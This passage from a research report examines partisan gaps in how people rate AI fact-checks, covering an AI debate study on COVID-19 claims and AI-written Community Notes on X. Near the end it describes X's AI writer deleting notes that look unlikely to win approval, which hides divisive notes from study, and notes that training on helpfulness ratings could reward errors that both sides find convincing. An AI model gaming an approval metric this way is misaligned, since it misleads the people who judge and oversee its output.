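| From Reuters and the Associated Press, second study | Not significant | 0.17 |

He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites like Snopes may explain part of the gap that remained. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about a point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict.

Raters' reactions can also depend on which AI system they think they are judging. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that the fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok. They did not differ in this way when it came from Perplexity, an AI search service. On X, the people who ask Grok for fact-checks are more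 often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. A company measuring the partisan gap should therefore hide the model's name, or it may partly measure what people think of the company behind the model.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) supports the same precaution. It found that an AI system corrects misconceptions less effectively when people think it is politically biased. However, an AI label does not always deter conservatives. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI fact-checks could be more effective than traditional methods at discouraging Republicans from engaging with misinformation. Her participants were all Republicans, so the experiment cannot show whether the partisan gap changed.

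Reference labels are also unreliable for the posts people bring to these systems. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Since fact-checkers disagree with one another on about two posts in five, a rater's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that the rater is biased.

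*Althea* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of searching. It compares people who searched for themselves with people who used different forms of an AI checking tool, with 961 participants in total. But the researchers recruited the 321 searchers in a later phase instead of randomly assigning them with the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also set out to measure accuracy, confidence and reasoning, not the gap between parties.

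### One AI adviser or two

The best evidence on how opposing beliefs affect the use of AI arguments comes from a study of COVID-19 claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and kept 68, 34 with mainstream scientific views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Beliefs about COVID-19 overlap with party affiliation in the United States but are not equivalent to it.

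The raters judged 121 claims that people had written and experts had checked against journal articles. One claim concerned whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Raters gave a verdict and a confidence score, went through three rounds of argument with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then gave a final verdict. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was correct about half the time. The model cited sources, and raters could ask it questions.

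Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The results by belief are more revealing:

| | Mainstream raters | Sceptical raters | Mainstream minus sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a debate | 64.2% | 62.0% | +2.2 points |
| After a debate | 71.1% | 69.0% | +2.1 points |
| Before a single adviser | 63.4% | 59.3% | +4.1 points |
| After a single adviser | 56.0% | 64.3% | −8.3 points |

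A cautious reading is that debate made both groups more accurate without widening the gap between them. Rahman and colleagues describe debate as equalising the groups' performance, but the groups were almost equal before the debates, and the gap was practically the same afterwards. The single adviser did change the gap, from a 4-point lead for mainstream raters to an 8-point lead for sceptics. However, the statistical test of whether the effect of belief differed between debate and the single adviser was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

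The published counts show where the 8-point gap came from. This table splits the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser was arguing for the correct answer:

| | Mainstream raters | Sceptical raters | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the correct answer | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 29% | 47% | 37% |

The two groups did about equally well when the adviser was right, but when it was wrong, it misled mainstream raters far more often. The 18-point difference is about three times its standard error if sessions are treated as independent, though that overstates the certainty because each person took part in several. Perhaps people who distrust official advice on COVID-19 also distrust a confident chatbot, or perhaps mainstream raters trusted the adviser more because it cited scientific sources.

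When the adviser argued against people who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of them still had it at the end. The share was 39.5% among mainstream raters and 60.9% among sceptics. This over-reliance created a gap between belief groups on claims where they had started out nearly level.

The size and direction of such a gap would depend on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, the sceptics' advantage disappears once the adviser is right about 81% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, mainstream raters would score about 83% and sceptics about 80%. But a company needs human raters mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, where the groups differed most. A test on mostly correct AI claims could therefore show a small gap overall even if the gap on incorrect claims were large.

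A single adviser that is right only half the time is also a weak baseline for judging debate. By the same calculation, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more accurate verdicts than debate did. That figure is close to the thresholds from the experiments on when an AI system's verdict is worth showing. The 6.9-point change from before to after debate is a better measure of debate's effect than its 10-point lead over the single adviser.

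Debate helped mainly by stopping people from giving up correct answers. Mainstream raters switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of sessions with a debate and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, while they switched from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions of either kind. Raters who were confident and wrong changed to the correct answer in 33% of debates and 42% of single-adviser sessions, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is no sign that debate is especially good at correcting firmly held mistakes, where partisan bias would be hardest to shift.

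Raters' stated confidence was more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but only slightly better than if they had always claimed to be 50% sure. Their Brier score, the average squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Lower scores are better, and always claiming 50% would score 0.25.

Two groups can be equally accurate and still disagree. If mainstream and sceptical raters each get seven claims out of ten right, they could agree on all ten or disagree on as many as six, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues compared the groups' accuracy, not their verdicts claim by claim, so a 2-point accuracy gap could accompany a large or a small partisan gap. The sessions took about 11 minutes each, almost three times as long as a typical search in the Michigan experiment.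 Since no group searched for itself or read the sources without the arguments, we don't know whether a search would have worked as well in less time.

The team also gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of the human raters and had it judge the debates as those people. These simulated raters were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the humans. But they gave the same verdict as the humans in only about 66% of cases. Raters with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Simulated raters may be useful for checking facts, but they would be a poor way to find out how real liberals and conservatives would disagree.

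### AI-written notes on X

X provides far more data, from raters whose political leanings its algorithm infers. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT ran an AI system that wrote Community Notes between November 2025 and January 2026. The system used one of xAI's Grok models to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and 42,521 users gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings.

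The researchers sorted raters by the position that X's bridging formula gives them, with those below −0.15 on the left and those above 0.15 on the right. Their group model predicts the average rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as follows:

rating = 0.785 + 0.098 (AI note) − 0.031 (left rater) − 0.059 (right rater) − 0.003 (AI note and left rater) − 0.086 (AI note and right rater)

Each term applies only when its description fits. For an AI note and a right-leaning rater, the sum is 0.785 + 0.098 − 0.059 − 0.086, or about 0.74. The other combinations give:

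| | Left | Neutral | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written notes | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| AI-written notes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

Every group rated AI notes higher than human notes, but the partisan gap was about four times as large for AI notes. The left rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and the right rated them only about 0.01 higher. The raw percentages also show a wider gap for AI notes. On average, 79.6% of left-leaning ratings and 73.1% of right-leaning ratings of AI notes were "helpful", a gap of 6.4 points. For human notes, the figures were 68.1% and 67.5%, a gap of 0.6 points.

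Treating the right as one group hides a further difference. Li and Bakker's main model uses each rater's exact position, p:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087p − 0.190p²

This gives the following predicted ratings:

| Rater's position | Human-written note | AI-written note | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (far left) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.89 | +0.10 |
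| +0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| +1 (far right) | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.17 |

AI notes' advantage reaches zero at about +0.55, and raters further to the right prefer human notes. The curve is least reliable at the extremes, because its squared term makes it bend there even if opinions don't follow that shape. Still, the claim that AI notes do better across the political spectrum is true of the three group averages but probably not of the most right-leaning raters.

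AI notes could have a wider average gap even if the typical AI note doesn't divide people more than the typical human note, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Human writers come from both sides, so the gaps on their notes may well cancel out, while a single AI writer with a slight lean would produce gaps that all point in the same direction. Researchers could check this by using X's published ratings to calculate the size of each note's gap, regardless of direction.

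### What might explain the wider gap

Part of the gap could come from the choice of posts, since nearly half of the posts with an AI note had no human one. On the 814 posts that had both kinds, the gap in "helpful" ratings was 5.0 points for AI notes and remained 0.6 for human notes. So the choice of posts seems to explain only about a quarter of the increase.

The timing of notes explains little of right-leaning raters' extra negativity towards AI notes. X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI's. A rater might therefore have learned the facts from a human note and found the later AI note unnecessary. But the extra negativity stayed almost exactly the same when Li and Bakker accounted for how long after publication each rating came, and it hardly changed when they accounted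 for a note's length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone. Neither adjustment fully captures the order in which someone read the notes.

The AI label is a more likely source of partisan division. Raters are told when a note is AI-generated, and the experiment with Grok and Perplexity found that knowing the source can divide the parties. But it is hard to predict which party would trust the labeled notes more. Republicans use Grok more than Democrats do, so a right-leaning rater who assumed that Grok had written a note might trust it more.

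The sources may matter as well. AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes far more often than human notes did, while human notes cited posts on X more than four times as often:

| Site | AI notes citing it | Human notes citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| X | 4.2% | 18.7% |

The AI's sources were more reliable on average, according to independent ratings. If conservatives distrust some of those outlets, better evidence could both raise the overall rating and widen the gap. The system had instructions to find sources from the left, centre and right, but these evidently did not prevent the gap. Li and Bakker did not test whether left- and right-leaning raters responded differently to particular outlets.

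This is also partly circular, because X infers people's positions from their past ratings. If those ratings separate left from right partly by how people react to notes that cite mainstream outlets, then AI notes that cite such outlets are bound to divide the two groups.

Finally, raters can find a note unhelpful even when it is accurate. Of the raters who found fault with an AI note, 42.5% gave as a reason that it was not needed, compared with 26.0% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that the AI often took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them. A conservative who sees a pedantic correction under a conservative joke may rate the note unhelpful while accepting every fact in it.

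The reason closest to a judgment of truth is "incorrect". Critical raters chose it about as often for AI notes (22.7% of their ratings) as for human notes (22.9%), but the published figures don't divide those reasons by the rater's politics. Comparing how often left- and right-leaning raters marked the same AI notes as incorrect would be one of the easiest ways to learn about partisan bias in judgments of AI claims, and X's public data should make it possible. Because giving a reason is optional, the comparison would be less precise than asking raters directly about accuracy.

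AI notes' overall advantage was also small when the same people judged both kinds of note. Among raters who saw an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% rated them equally, 15.8% preferred the AI note and 13.2% preferred the human one. Much of the difference in average ratings may therefore reflect who chose to rate each kind of note.

### The growing share of AI notes

AI-written notes were still a minority when Li and Bakker ran their system. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. X showed 18.0% of these to all users, more than double the rate for human notes. In Li and Bakker's study, the rate was lower for their AI's notes (13.1%) than for human ones (18.0%). They compared notes on posts that users had already flagged, whereas R Street's human notes probably included many on obscure posts,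 where few people rated them.

AI's share of notes then grew quickly. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reported in October that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. People and AI systems also write notes together, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes notes that an AI system drafts for human contributors to rate. Including these, AI now writes or helps write slightly more than half of visible notes.

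X's own team gives the most detailed account in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that in June 2026 the company's AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while using only 22% of ratings. Only AI systems had proposed notes on 42% of the posts with a visible note, and only people had on 30%. On many posts, therefore, raters now decide whether to accept an AI system's account of the facts and the evidence it has chosen.

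The paper does not compare how left- and right-leaning raters judged these notes, and the system's design will make that comparison harder. X gives established AI writers a running count of ratings from raters on the left, in the middle and on the right. The company's writer checks these counts every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to win approval, sometimes after only three ratings. Suppose it submits 100 notes, of which 30 have a partisan gap of 0.40 and 70 have a gap of 0.05, for an average of 0.155. If it deletes 20 of the divisive notes, the average falls by two-fifths, to about 0.09, although no rater has become less partisan. Studies of how people judge AI claims will need to include the deleted notes.

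Miller and colleagues also trained one of their models on what people had previously found helpful. Because a note needs approval from both sides, appealing to only one earns little reward. But the training could still reward an error that both sides find convincing, and neither the deletions nor the bridging formula would catch it.

X is unusually well placed to test the effect of evidence. It could hide the AI label from a random half of raters. Then, among both those who see the label and those who don't, it could ask a random half to link to a page the note doesn't cite before rating it. If X also asked everyone whether the note was accurate, as well as whether it was helpful, comparing the four groups would show how much of the partisan gap comes from the label and whether searching narrows the gap. Many volunteers might refuse the extra work, as many did in the Michigan and Aslett experiments,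 so X would have to track dropouts from each group as carefully as it tracks ratings.
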